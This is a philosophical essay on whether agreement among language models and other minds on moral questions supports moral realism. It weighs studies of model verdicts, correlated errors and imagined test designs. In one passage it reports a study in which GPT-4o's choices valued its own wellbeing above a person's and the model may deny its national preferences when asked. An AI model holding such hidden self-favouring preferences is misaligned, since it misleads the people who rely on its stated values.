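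*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports a larger test, in which five models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios written by Madur. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Their overall agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the other 21 scenarios was 0.08, but a low score was inevitable because Madur had selected them for the models' disagreement.

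These results have the same form as the earlier example of five minds and a yes-or-no question. Minds answering at random would be unanimous on about six scenarios in 100. Independent minds could be unanimous on 79 only if each gave the usual answer about 95% of the time. They would then split three to two on about two scenarios, but Madur's figures imply six such splits. So nearly all the models seem to agree on many questions and to differ a good deal on a few. Shared training could produce that pattern, but so could a mix of easy and hard questions.

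Models may also agree on verdicts but give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for some, choose the principles behind their verdict, such as harm, honesty or justice. Pairs of leading models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and pairs of people 88% of the time.

The reasons differed more. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' sets of principles by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in either. If one judge picks harm and honesty and another picks only harm, the overlap is 1/2. In everyday cases of wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.69 between two models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a model and a person.

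The last figure is surprising because a model that simply gave the most typical human reasons should match individual people at least as well as they match one another. So the models seem to share something with one another that they don't share with these people. This inference is tentative, because only five people took part, and the overlap between models and people would also be low if models tended to list more principles than people do.

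### Growing more alike, and less like us

Agreement between models might be better evidence for moral realism if it increased as they became more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models' preferences, which tended to be more alike the more capable the models were. They repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They used the choices to calculate how strongly each model favoured each outcome.

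Preferences aren't moral verdicts, however. Someone can want a parrot without thinking it wrong not to own one. Some of the apparent convergence may also come from stronger models answering more carefully. The weaker models more often gave inconsistent answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two people with identical tastes will seem to differ if they fill in a questionnaire carelessly, and will seem to converge once they pay attention.

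*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) appears to contradict this, since its abstract reports that differences grow as models become more capable, but most of the growing difference was between models and people. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. As models became larger and more capable, they came to rate disloyalty and disobedience as less serious than the Americans did, and harm, unfairness and infringements of liberty as more serious.

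Models' moral ratings can diverge from people's without diverging from each other. In an invented example, people give disloyalty an average rating of 2.5, two early models give it 2.3 and 2.1, and two later ones give it 1.3 and 1.1. The gap between models and people has grown by one point, but the later models are as close to each other as the early ones were. Kirgis, however, found lasting differences between companies' models, with OpenAI's forming a particularly distinct group.

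In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same model gives the same moral judgements in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Across 13 models that anyone can download, judgements varied a lot between languages. One set of dilemmas came with verdicts from native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with those verdicts, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

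The reasoning varied less than the judgements. In explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the model the researchers studied most closely, the reasoning was based mainly on consequences in every language except Hindi, where it was based mainly on duties. Another language model classified most of the explanations, although a human expert checked a sample of 40 and largely agreed with its classifications.

These findings are compatible. Capable models from different companies mostly agree when the question is in English, but they differ from ordinary Americans in how seriously they take some kinds of wrongdoing, and a single model may give different verdicts in different languages. The differences between languages are a problem for the view that the models have discovered moral truths, because a person who has discovered that cruelty is wrong still knows it when speaking Hindi. The models are probably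 worse at Hindi, but in that case their moral judgements depend on how well they handle a language, and so probably on how much text in that language they were trained on.

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. Kirgis's list goes back to GPT-3.5, and even Madur's models, current in the spring of 2026, now have successors. The level of agreement may have changed since, but its two main sources probably have not.

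### The text

The first source is the training text. Companies rarely publish theirs, but they all draw heavily on the public internet, so their training texts must overlap a lot. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap makes capable models' preferences alike, though they didn't test this.

There is better evidence that text can supply a model with moral concepts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. One model in each pair had only learned to predict text, while the other had also gone through post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model answers. They recorded each model's internal activity while it processed descriptions of cruelty, cheating, betrayal and so on.

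Even without post-training, the models' internal representations distinguished between these moral concerns in ways that matched how people had labelled Reddit posts. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these internal patterns, the model's moral answers shifted in the expected direction, so the patterns affect its behaviour. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) likewise concludes that moral representations can form from the statistics of text alone, at least in the OLMo family of models.

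But a model that can tell cruelty from betrayal needn't condemn either. A historian can know what a medieval court counted as heresy without thinking heresy is wrong. These experiments show where models probably get their moral concepts, but they are weaker evidence about why models rank care above loyalty.

Farid and colleagues searched a model's training text for phrases matching its moral answers. They used OLMo-2-32B because its training text is public. Only about 3% of the wording in its English answers matched, word for word, the passages they found. When the model answered in another language, most of the matching documents were in that language too. For example, among matching documents with a web address, about 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. The researchers conclude that similar moral reasoning can come from quite different training text.

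This counts against the simplest version of the shared-bias objection, on which a model copies moral verdicts from its training text. But the text can be a common cause of agreement even without copying, just as two pupils taught from the same catechism can explain it in different words.

The different sources for different languages are more interesting, but they fall well short of showing independence. OLMo learned from all its text together, so English writing about ethics may influence its Russian answers even when the matching phrases are Russian. The close analysis of reasoning across languages used a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose training text outsiders cannot search. The researchers also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the judgement.

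Training may make models more uniform than the people whose writing they learned from. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral views that models attributed to different countries with international survey results. The models understated how much people disagree. They were very small and included GPT-2, from 2019, so newer models may do much better. But if larger models also understate disagreement, they could agree with each other on questions that divide the people they learned from.

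### What developers ask for

Post-training is the second source of agreement. Developers give a model examples of good answers, reward the answers that people prefer, and in some cases train it to follow written principles. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave.

If a company trains a model to be honest and the model then says that honesty matters, its statement shows what the company wanted. That isn't evidence that honesty does matter, because the training would have produced the same statement either way.

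Models from different companies can agree even if the companies don't copy each other. The companies all sell to the public, and none of them wants a model that insults customers or helps someone poison people. Similar commercial and legal pressures lead them to give their models similar instructions, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both live in water. Comparing models from more companies therefore reduces the influence of any one company's peculiarities, but not the influence of aims they all share.

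It is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the training text and how much from post-training. Neuman and colleagues guess that models get their knowledge of philosophy from the text and their caution and politeness from post-training, but they point out that nobody outside the AI companies can run the experiment that would settle the question. Yu and colleagues were able to compare models before and after post-training, and found that it changed some parts of the models' moral structure but not others.

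Kirgis suggests one way post-training might matter. Stories about loyalty often set it against honesty, as when an employee must decide whether to cover for a colleague. If developers reward honesty, models could learn to treat disloyalty as a minor fault, even if no one intended it. Kirgis could not test this, but the models group by company, as we'd expect if post-training had a large influence.

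Of the training documents with phrases matching OLMo's English answers, 96% came from the first stage of training and under 3% from post-training. These counts are a poor guide to post-training's influence, because post-training uses far less text and aims it directly at how the model answers.

In Madur's test, the five companies' models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, even though the companies had used noticeably different post-training methods. This suggests that no single method was responsible for the agreement. Post-training could still explain it, because different methods can aim at the same behaviour.

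People wrote most of the text that AI models learn from, and people decided what to ask for in post-training. If either explains why models agree on moral questions, their agreement is mostly evidence of human moral opinion, which we could have consulted directly. So it may not matter much to the argument about moral realism which source is more important.

### Shared mistakes

When two students both get a sum right, we can't tell whether one copied from the other, because both could have worked it out. We have much more reason to suspect copying if they give the same wrong answer. Researchers can look for common causes among language models in the same way, by checking whether the models give the same wrong answers to questions with known answers.

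In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs of models matched on 42% of their joint errors, compared with about 13% for random picking.

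Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors than other models did. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Random picking is too low a baseline for judging how often models choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who have never met also fall for the same trick questions. And when very accurate models agree on a "wrong" answer, the answer key may sometimes be wrong. So some of this agreement may have causes other than shared training.

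Even so, the result weakens the case that models are getting closer to the truth when their preferences become more alike as they become more capable. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors also become more alike as the models become more accurate. We should therefore expect growing agreement even on questions where the models are wrong.

A forecasting study gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence several models provide. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of each of 568 events. Each model's error was the difference between its forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Excluding questions whose outcomes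 the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

To see what a correlation of 0.77 does, suppose we average *n* estimates. Each has an error with variance *s*² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the average is then

*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the correlated ones are worth:

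*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. The next table also shows the result for a correlation of 0.2, which is in the range Spiro cites for human forecasters.

| Number of estimates | Worth, if *r* = 0.2 | Worth, if *r* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Even a hundred models would be worth only 1.3 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3 as the figure for three models, but that is the limit the formula approaches as the number of models grows.)

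The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much bias the models share, because any two sensible forecasters will be surprised by the same unexpected events. For example, if two forecasters both give every coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors match perfectly. Both forecasts are too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, yet neither forecaster has made a mistake.

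Spiro also found that human forecasters, before ChatGPT existed, tended to overestimate the chances of events in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. We'd expect this if the models had absorbed human biases from text, but the correlation is based on only five subject areas and could be a fluke.

We can't simply apply the formula to moral questions. To calculate *r*, we'd need to know the models' moral errors, which means knowing the right answers. An anti-realist who thinks there are no right answers would say there are no errors to correlate. The formula also concerns the average of several numbers, while the argument for realism relies on several minds giving the same verdict. The models' errors might also be more or less correlated in ethics than in predictions of future events.

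If three models also count as only about 1.2 independent minds on moral questions, their agreement should barely change anyone's confidence in moral realism, even on the generous assumptions of the five-minds example. In that example, a single mind's verdict gave a Bayes factor of exactly 1, and two independent minds that agreed would give a factor of only 1.36.

### When a departure would tell us more

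If models are likely to agree whether or not realism is true, their disagreements deserve more attention. In the earlier calculation that assumed a common cause was probable, disagreement was somewhat stronger evidence against realism than agreement was for it.

So far, models seem to disagree in the same places as people. Madur notes that most of the 21 disputed scenarios were ones that moral philosophers already argue about. This is to be expected if models get their moral views from human text, since they should agree where the text is nearly unanimous and split where it is divided. A realist can answer that hard moral questions are hard for everyone. Both explanations fit the pattern, so it doesn't favour either.

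It would be more interesting if models agreed on a question that divides human writers, but even that agreement could come from the text they learned from. If 55% of what people write about a question says yes, five models that always give the more common answer will all say yes. Agreement on a view that only a minority of human writers hold would be harder to explain in this way.

Madur also tested whether extra reasoning makes models agree more, as Parfit's kind of realism would suggest. Each model judged every scenario three times with little or no reasoning and three times with more, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. On the disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs among the five models agreed with less reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with more.

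The improvement on the disputed scenarios is weak evidence that reasoning helped. Madur chose those scenarios because the models disagreed on them at first, and disagreement selected this way tends to shrink on any second test, just as students with the worst marks on one exam tend to do better on the next. Across all 100 scenarios, the agreement score rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. The improvement on the disputed scenarios wasn't statistically significant after Madur corrected for the number of tests in the study.

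Reasoning more often changed the moral theory that models cited than the verdict they reached. Claude, for instance, switched theories on 9% of the scenarios but changed its verdict on only 1%. If a model can change its justification and keep its conclusion, we have some reason to doubt that the justification produced the conclusion.

Agreement among models would be stronger evidence for moral realism if it departed from the text they learned from. Suppose several companies' models all concluded that eating animals is wrong, although most of their training text treats eating meat as normal and no developer had trained them to object to it. They couldn't have got this view by repeating the majority view in that text.

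The models might still have got this view indirectly from human writing, which is full of the claim that causing needless suffering is wrong and includes plenty of arguments for applying it to animals. A model more consistent than most writers could combine the two, like the person in Hopster's example who condemns dog fighting and then gives up factory-farmed meat. An anti-realist can accept that consistent minds with the same premises reach the same conclusion. The departure would show that the models weren't just repeating what they had read, but not whether the premises are objectively true or merely human.

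A departure from human moral views can also be a mistake rather than a moral discovery. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valuing its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Hardly anyone holds these views, and the researchers say the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

As with the helpful rats and the murderous lions, it would be unfair to dismiss these results as errors but welcome a departure about animals just because we like it more. A departure deserves more weight if the model gives an argument that people can check, if other models independently reach the same view, and if its answer stays the same when the question is translated or reworded.

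We don't yet know whether models' moral views depart at all from those in their training text. Kirgis compared models with a cross-section of Americans, who differ from the people who write most of the internet. Models that treat disloyalty lightly may just agree with the people who wrote their training text. Outsiders can't check this for commercial models, but they could for OLMo by sampling what its training text says about eating animals, counting the passages that approve, and comparing the result with the model's answers before and after post-training. Any departure would be much easier to interpret in a model built to avoid human moral text altogether.

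## What a test that separates the explanations would need

If a model had never read any human ethics, nobody could attribute its moral views to human text. But it wouldn't have learned the word "wrong", so someone would have to work out whether any of its own words meant the same thing. The less a mind has in common with us, the stronger the evidence its agreement would provide, but the harder it is to tell whether it agrees.

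### Recognising a moral view

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or translator. Suppose she says "zorp" whenever it rains. The obvious interpretation, "it's raining", assumes that she has noticed the rain. If she might believe anything, "zorp" could just as well mean "it's dry", and she could be wrong every time she says it.

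According to Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought interpretation couldn't begin without this assumption. He later extended it to values, so the interpreter must also assume that the speaker cares about many of the same things.

An interpreter who translates charitably may build the moral agreement she is looking for into her translation. Suppose she translates an alien's word "zib" as "wrong" because the alien applies it to torture, theft and betrayal. She can't then use that translation as evidence that the alien agrees with us about torture, because she assumed that agreement when she translated the word.

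This mistake is easy to make. Suppose an interpreter is studying a language with 20 words whose meanings she doesn't know. None of them is moral, and each applies to any given act with probability 1/2. She looks for a word that covers five acts that humans condemn. Any one word has a 1/32 chance of covering all five, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 0.47. So nearly half the time she will mistakenly conclude that the language has a word for "wrong". If she then tries the word on five new acts, the chance that it covers them all is again 1/32. Researchers should therefore use one set of cases to settle the translation and another to test for agreement.

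They could also identify a moral word by what speakers do with it. When people call an act wrong, they usually try to avoid it, blame others who do it and feel guilty if they do it themselves. If "zib" had this role among the aliens, it would be a good candidate for a moral word even if it applied to whistling and not to theft. Learning which acts the aliens called zib would then be a real discovery.

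### Same word, different property

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, imagine humans and Martians who use moral words in much the same way but would reach different moral theories after ideal reflection. Humans would all judge acts by their consequences, and Martians would all judge them by a set of duties. Horgan and Timmons think each side would still translate the other's moral words into its own, and that the two would argue about ethics when they met.

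In earlier papers, they had told a similar story about Moral Twin Earth, a near-copy of our planet. Its inhabitants judge people and actions with words spelled like our "good" and "right", but a different natural property guides their use of these words than guides ours.

Both stories are aimed at the kind of naturalist realism that Boyd defends. On this view, "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word, as "water" refers to H₂O. The twins' "good" would then refer to something else, and the two peoples couldn't really disagree about what is good. They would be like one person who says "The national president is a crook" and another who denies it, when they are talking about different countries. Horgan and Timmons think this plainly misdescribes a moral argument.

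The same theory also makes agreement harder to establish. If humans and twins both say that breaking promises is wrong, but their words refer to different properties, they agree no more than two people who each call their own president a crook. A naturalist of this kind who wants to use Hasan's argument has to show that the minds give the same answers and that they are responding to the same property.

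A useful test would include many cases in which different moral reasons lead to different verdicts. Most broken promises do harm, so someone who cares only about consequences and someone who cares about duties will condemn most of the same ones. They would disagree about whether to keep a secret promise to a dying man to spend his money on his garden, when the money would do far more good in a hospital. Such cases would also matter when comparing language models with people, since the two often reach the same verdict for different reasons.

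According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the standard naturalist replies are to explain away the intuition that we and the twins share a meaning, or to give a different account of moral language that allows for it. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that such intuitions are no evidence about meaning. Dowell's reasons are that the story asks us to judge what people mean in a language we don't speak, and that theories of meaning are empirical, like theories in biology. If Dowell is right, we would have to study how a very intelligent octopus uses a word of its own to know whether it means "wrong" by it.

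Even after a successful translation, a further worry remains. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) asks what to do if I know that I ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, where ought* is a rival concept resembling ought. Both claims may be true, and it's hard to ask which concept I should act on without using one of them.

Shamik Dasgupta, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues that there is no right answer to the question of which ethical concepts to use, because many are on a par. If so, minds that all adopted our concept of wrongness would be like countries that all adopted the metre. Their measurements could agree and be true, but the metre still wouldn't be the *correct* unit of length. Dasgupta's view seems open to evidence, however. If nothing favours one set of concepts, we'd expect minds with different needs to end up with different ones. If they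 all settled on the same set, and nobody could find a practical reason for it, his view would be less plausible.

### Claims too vague to disagree with

Horgan and Timmons argue that the moral platitudes everybody accepts are too thin to pick out any particular property, so they can't fix the meaning of moral words. One such platitude is that if an act is wrong, all things considered, one ought not to do it. Agreement on these platitudes is also no use as evidence, since we wouldn't have translated a mind's word as "wrong" if that mind had rejected them.

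"Cruelty is wrong" is not much better, because "cruelty" already means something like causing pain without good reason. Two minds can both condemn cruelty and still disagree about whether keeping hens in battery cages is cruel.

Horgan and Timmons quote Hilary Putnam's account of a deep disagreement with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick. Putnam and Nozick both thought it would be very bad if poor children grew up unable to read. But Nozick, as Putnam describes him, thought that even public schools were morally wrong and that only private charity should solve the problem. A questionnaire that asked only whether illiteracy is bad would have recorded the two as agreeing.

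The test would need moral claims that specify who does what to whom and in what circumstances, such as "It is wrong to kill a healthy hen for soup when there is other food in the house." Questions with numerical answers would be better, because the answers are less likely to match by accident. For example, researchers could ask how many hours of pain for a hen are as bad as one hour of similar pain for a human.

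### Which minds to sample

A forum reader of Hasan's essay objected that anyone able to design minds could easily make them believe any ethical theory. One company could build a hundred Kantian machines and another a hundred utilitarian ones. Whether different minds agree would then depend on which machines we counted, and we have no list of all possible minds to draw a fair sample from.

Hasan replied that a designer who can force a view on a mind can also choose not to. He suggested starting with minds that already exist and idealising them, which means improving their thinking while adding as little of our own as possible. The reader answered that idealised humans would all start from much the same moral intuitions. Hasan thought that greater intelligence might change the intuitions, or at least people's confidence in them. For example, he is surer that it's bad to hurt someone for nobody's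 benefit than that murderers deserve punishment, and cleverer people might weigh such intuitions differently. He may be right, but people who start with similar intuitions can also change them in similar ways.

Idealising a mind involves choices that could determine the result. For example, an engineer who makes an octopus more intelligent must decide whether it should also feel the pain of other animals more vividly, on the grounds that it's now better informed, or keep whatever indifference it had. The first choice will probably produce a gentler octopus.

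Hasan also suggested letting simulated minds evolve for millions of generations. The reader replied that natural selection would favour minds that believed morality consists in leaving as many descendants as possible, which wouldn't make it true. Hasan conceded the point, though another commenter observed that humans evolved and don't believe this. Whoever is right, the evolutionary version of the shared-bias objection still applies, because the minds would have been shaped by whatever helped them multiply in the simulation.

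AI philosophers face a similar problem. Hasan reports that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog has proposed several ways to build them, including training machines by grading their philosophical work. If people do the grading, or supervise the machines that do, the graders' opinions could become a common cause of everything the AI philosophers agree on.

Researchers who can design minds could run a better experiment. They could build forty machines and randomly assign them to two groups, one that starts out convinced that it's fine to kill hens for soup and one convinced that it's wrong. All forty would then get the same facts and the same time to think. If both groups end up believing it's wrong, their starting views can't explain the agreement. If neither group changes its view, that counts against the kind of realism, such as Parfit's, on which good reasoning leads to moral truth.

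The experiment would need two comparisons. In one, the groups of machines would start with opposite views on a mathematical question, to check that they can correct a mistake by thinking. In the other, they would start with opposite tastes in sport, such as preferring cricket or baseball. If they came to agree about sport as readily as about the moral question of hens, the procedure would probably be producing the agreement.

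Researchers could run this test now with language models, but both groups would have learned from the same human text, which might lead them to similar moral views.

### An octopus that can do philosophy

A new kind of mind helps most when it can rule out an explanation that earlier minds could not. Hasan proposes copying an animal's mind into a computer, raising its intelligence to human level or higher, and seeing what moral intuitions it has, if any. He starts with the fruit fly, because researchers had mapped all 139,255 neurons of an adult fly's brain by 2024. He suggests repeating the experiment with an octopus, whose brain is barely centralised, and with other animals.

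The octopus is the more useful of the two because it has little of the parental care or long partnership from which human morality may have grown. Most octopuses live largely alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young get no upbringing. If an intelligent octopus thought it wrong to let a stranger's child starve, neither shared ancestry nor the benefits of cooperation would easily explain why.

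Hasan admits that the phrase "scale its cognitive faculties up" is "doing a lot of heavy lifting". A fly can't reason about ethics, so engineers would have to add something to its brain, and its moral views might come from whatever they added. It would also need a language. If it learned one from human books, it would pick up human opinions too. If simulated octopuses invented their own language, they would have neighbours and therefore a reason to cooperate, and we would again have to guess what a word like "zib" means.

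The experiment is also far from possible. A map of a brain shows which neurons connect to which, but not everything about how each one behaves or how the connections change as the animal learns. The fly simulations that now run on a laptop use only a rough model of each neuron. Nobody has mapped all the neurons of an octopus, which has around 500 million, about 3,600 times as many as the fly. Most of them are in its arms.

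### Models with restricted reading

Language models trained only on old text already exist. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced a family of them called Ranke-4B, the earliest of which was trained on text written no later than 1913. If a capable model of this kind thought hard about colonial rule and rejected it more firmly than most writers of its time, later opinion could not explain the rejection.

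If a model trained only on text from before 1913 condemned colonialism, human text could still explain the result, because colonialism already had critics and the model might combine their arguments with premises that everyone accepted. To run the same test on slavery, researchers would need text from before the abolitionist movement, and there may not be enough of it to train a model that reasons well. Ranke-4B is already very small by current standards. Modern views could also get in through modern introductions to old texts, wrongly dated texts, or the training that teaches the model to hold a conversation. Even a clean success would show only that the model had anticipated later human opinion, and counting that as moral insight assumes that the later opinion was right.

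A more ambitious plan is to remove all moral content from the training text. Filtering by subject can work. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a model trained without text on certain dangerous topics in biology knew little about them but was otherwise about as capable as one trained on unfiltered text. Ethics would be much harder to remove, because it isn't confined to a few subjects. Novels, news reports, court rulings and restaurant reviews are full of praise and blame, and words such as "thief" and "victim" imply a moral judgement.

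If the filter removed all of that, the model might know too little about people to judge anything. If it kept the facts about pain, death and what creatures try to avoid, the model could perhaps consider a moral question, but someone would first have to explain what "wrong" means. Explaining it with examples would put back the verdicts the filter had removed. Researchers could instead describe the word's role, roughly as I did for "zib" above, and then ask the model about cases. If the model agreed with humans on those cases, human moral text would be a poor explanation, but the model could still have picked up human concerns from which facts people chose to record. No capable model of this kind seems to exist yet.

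### Agents that learn without human text

Programs that learn from rewards alone, like those that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, don't learn from human text and have no biological ancestors. Researchers could also remove the benefits of cooperation by putting such a program in a simulated world with creatures that can neither help nor harm it, and letting it gain a little by destroying them. If the program spared the creatures although nothing in its rewards or surroundings encouraged that, all three explanations that Hasan lists would fail to explain it.

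This test is feasible today, but almost everyone would expect the program to destroy the creatures, because its rewards favour doing so. That result needn't trouble realists, since they don't suppose that a simple program can detect moral truth. Because both sides expect it, its Bayes factor is close to 1. If a program did spare the creatures, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the code.

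The test would become interesting if the agents could reflect on what they were doing and argue about it. At present, the only machines that can do that learned how from human text.

### What each explanation predicts

The choice of moral claim matters as much as the choice of minds. The table shows what we would expect for four kinds of claim under each explanation. The column on human text applies only to minds that have learned from such text.

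| Claim | Human text | Shared evolution | Cooperation | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocity:** it is wrong to cheat a partner who has dealt fairly | Agreement | Agreement among social animals | Agreement among minds that deal with each other repeatedly | Nothing alone. Most moral theories add agreement |
| **Favouring kin:** a parent should save their own child before two strangers | Agreement, with some dissent from philosophers | Agreement among animals that raise their young | No reason to agree for minds without relatives | Nothing alone. Common-sense morality adds agreement, simple utilitarianism adds rejection |
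| **Impartial concern:** a distant stranger's pain matters as much as a neighbour's | Agreement in principle, but not about what to give up | Mostly rejection | Rejection, except for possible partners | Nothing alone. Sidgwick's axioms add agreement |
| **Protecting the powerless:** it is wrong to kill a hen for soup when there is other food | Condemnation of cruelty, acceptance of meat | Some concern among animals that care for their young | Indifference | Nothing alone. Theories that give animals' lives great weight add agreement |

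Realism on its own predicts nothing about these claims. It implies that there is a truth about killing hens, but not what that truth is. If we add that minds can detect moral truths, we should expect capable minds to agree on *some* answer, but we need a particular moral theory to predict which one.

This lets realists keep their view even if the test goes against them. Someone who expects very different minds to condemn killing hens, and finds that they all approve of it, can abandon the moral theory behind that prediction and remain a realist. That's reasonable, but it has a drawback.

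The earlier example of five independent minds shows how large the loss is. Suppose that if realism is true, "wrong" and "permissible" are equally likely to be the right answer about the hen, and each mind finds the right answer with probability 0.8. Suppose also that if realism is false, only the benefits of cooperation influence the minds, so each says "permissible" with probability 0.8.

| Result | Probability if realism is true | Probability if realism is false | Bayes factor |
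|---|---|---|---|
| All five say "wrong" | 0.164 | 0.00032 | 512 |
| All five say "permissible" | 0.164 | 0.328 | 0.5 |

The minds are unanimous in both cases, but one result strongly supports realism and the other halves the odds of realism. Hasan's general claim that agreement favours realism is too simple, because agreement is evidence against realism when a rival explanation predicts it better.

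The factor of 512 is far too high because it assumes that cooperation is the only rival explanation. Suppose we also include the common cause from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.1, and it is equally likely to push the minds towards either answer. The factor for five verdicts of "wrong" then falls to about 4.3. That would still be respectable evidence, and stronger than agreement about reciprocity, which cooperation already explains.

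### What to settle in advance

Researchers would need to register a test of moral agreement before it starts, because both sides could easily explain away an unwelcome result. Medical researchers do this with trials so that they can't choose afterwards which result to report.

The researchers should publish the exact wording of every claim, and say which cases they will use to translate the minds' words and which they will save for the test. They should also promise to report all the answers, not only the unanimous ones.

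Researchers also need a rule for which minds to include, preferably one based on abilities unrelated to ethics, such as solving mathematical problems and noticing their own mistakes. Without such a rule, they might be tempted to exclude any mind that approved of torture on the grounds that it must have misunderstood the question. They should also count "nothing is right or wrong" as an answer when it comes from a mind that understands the question.

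Realists should say before the test what would count as failure and how much it would lower their confidence. For example, they might accept that realism has failed the test if machines that start with opposite moral views are still as far apart after long reflection, or if minds of every kind agree only on claims that the need to cooperate would explain.

Anti-realists should also state in advance which common causes and shared pressures they have in mind, what each one predicts, and what would change their minds. For example, an anti-realist who gives realism a probability of 1 in 100 might write down that they would raise it to 1 in 10 if intelligent octopuses, raised without human text, condemned killing hens, which implies a Bayes factor of 11.
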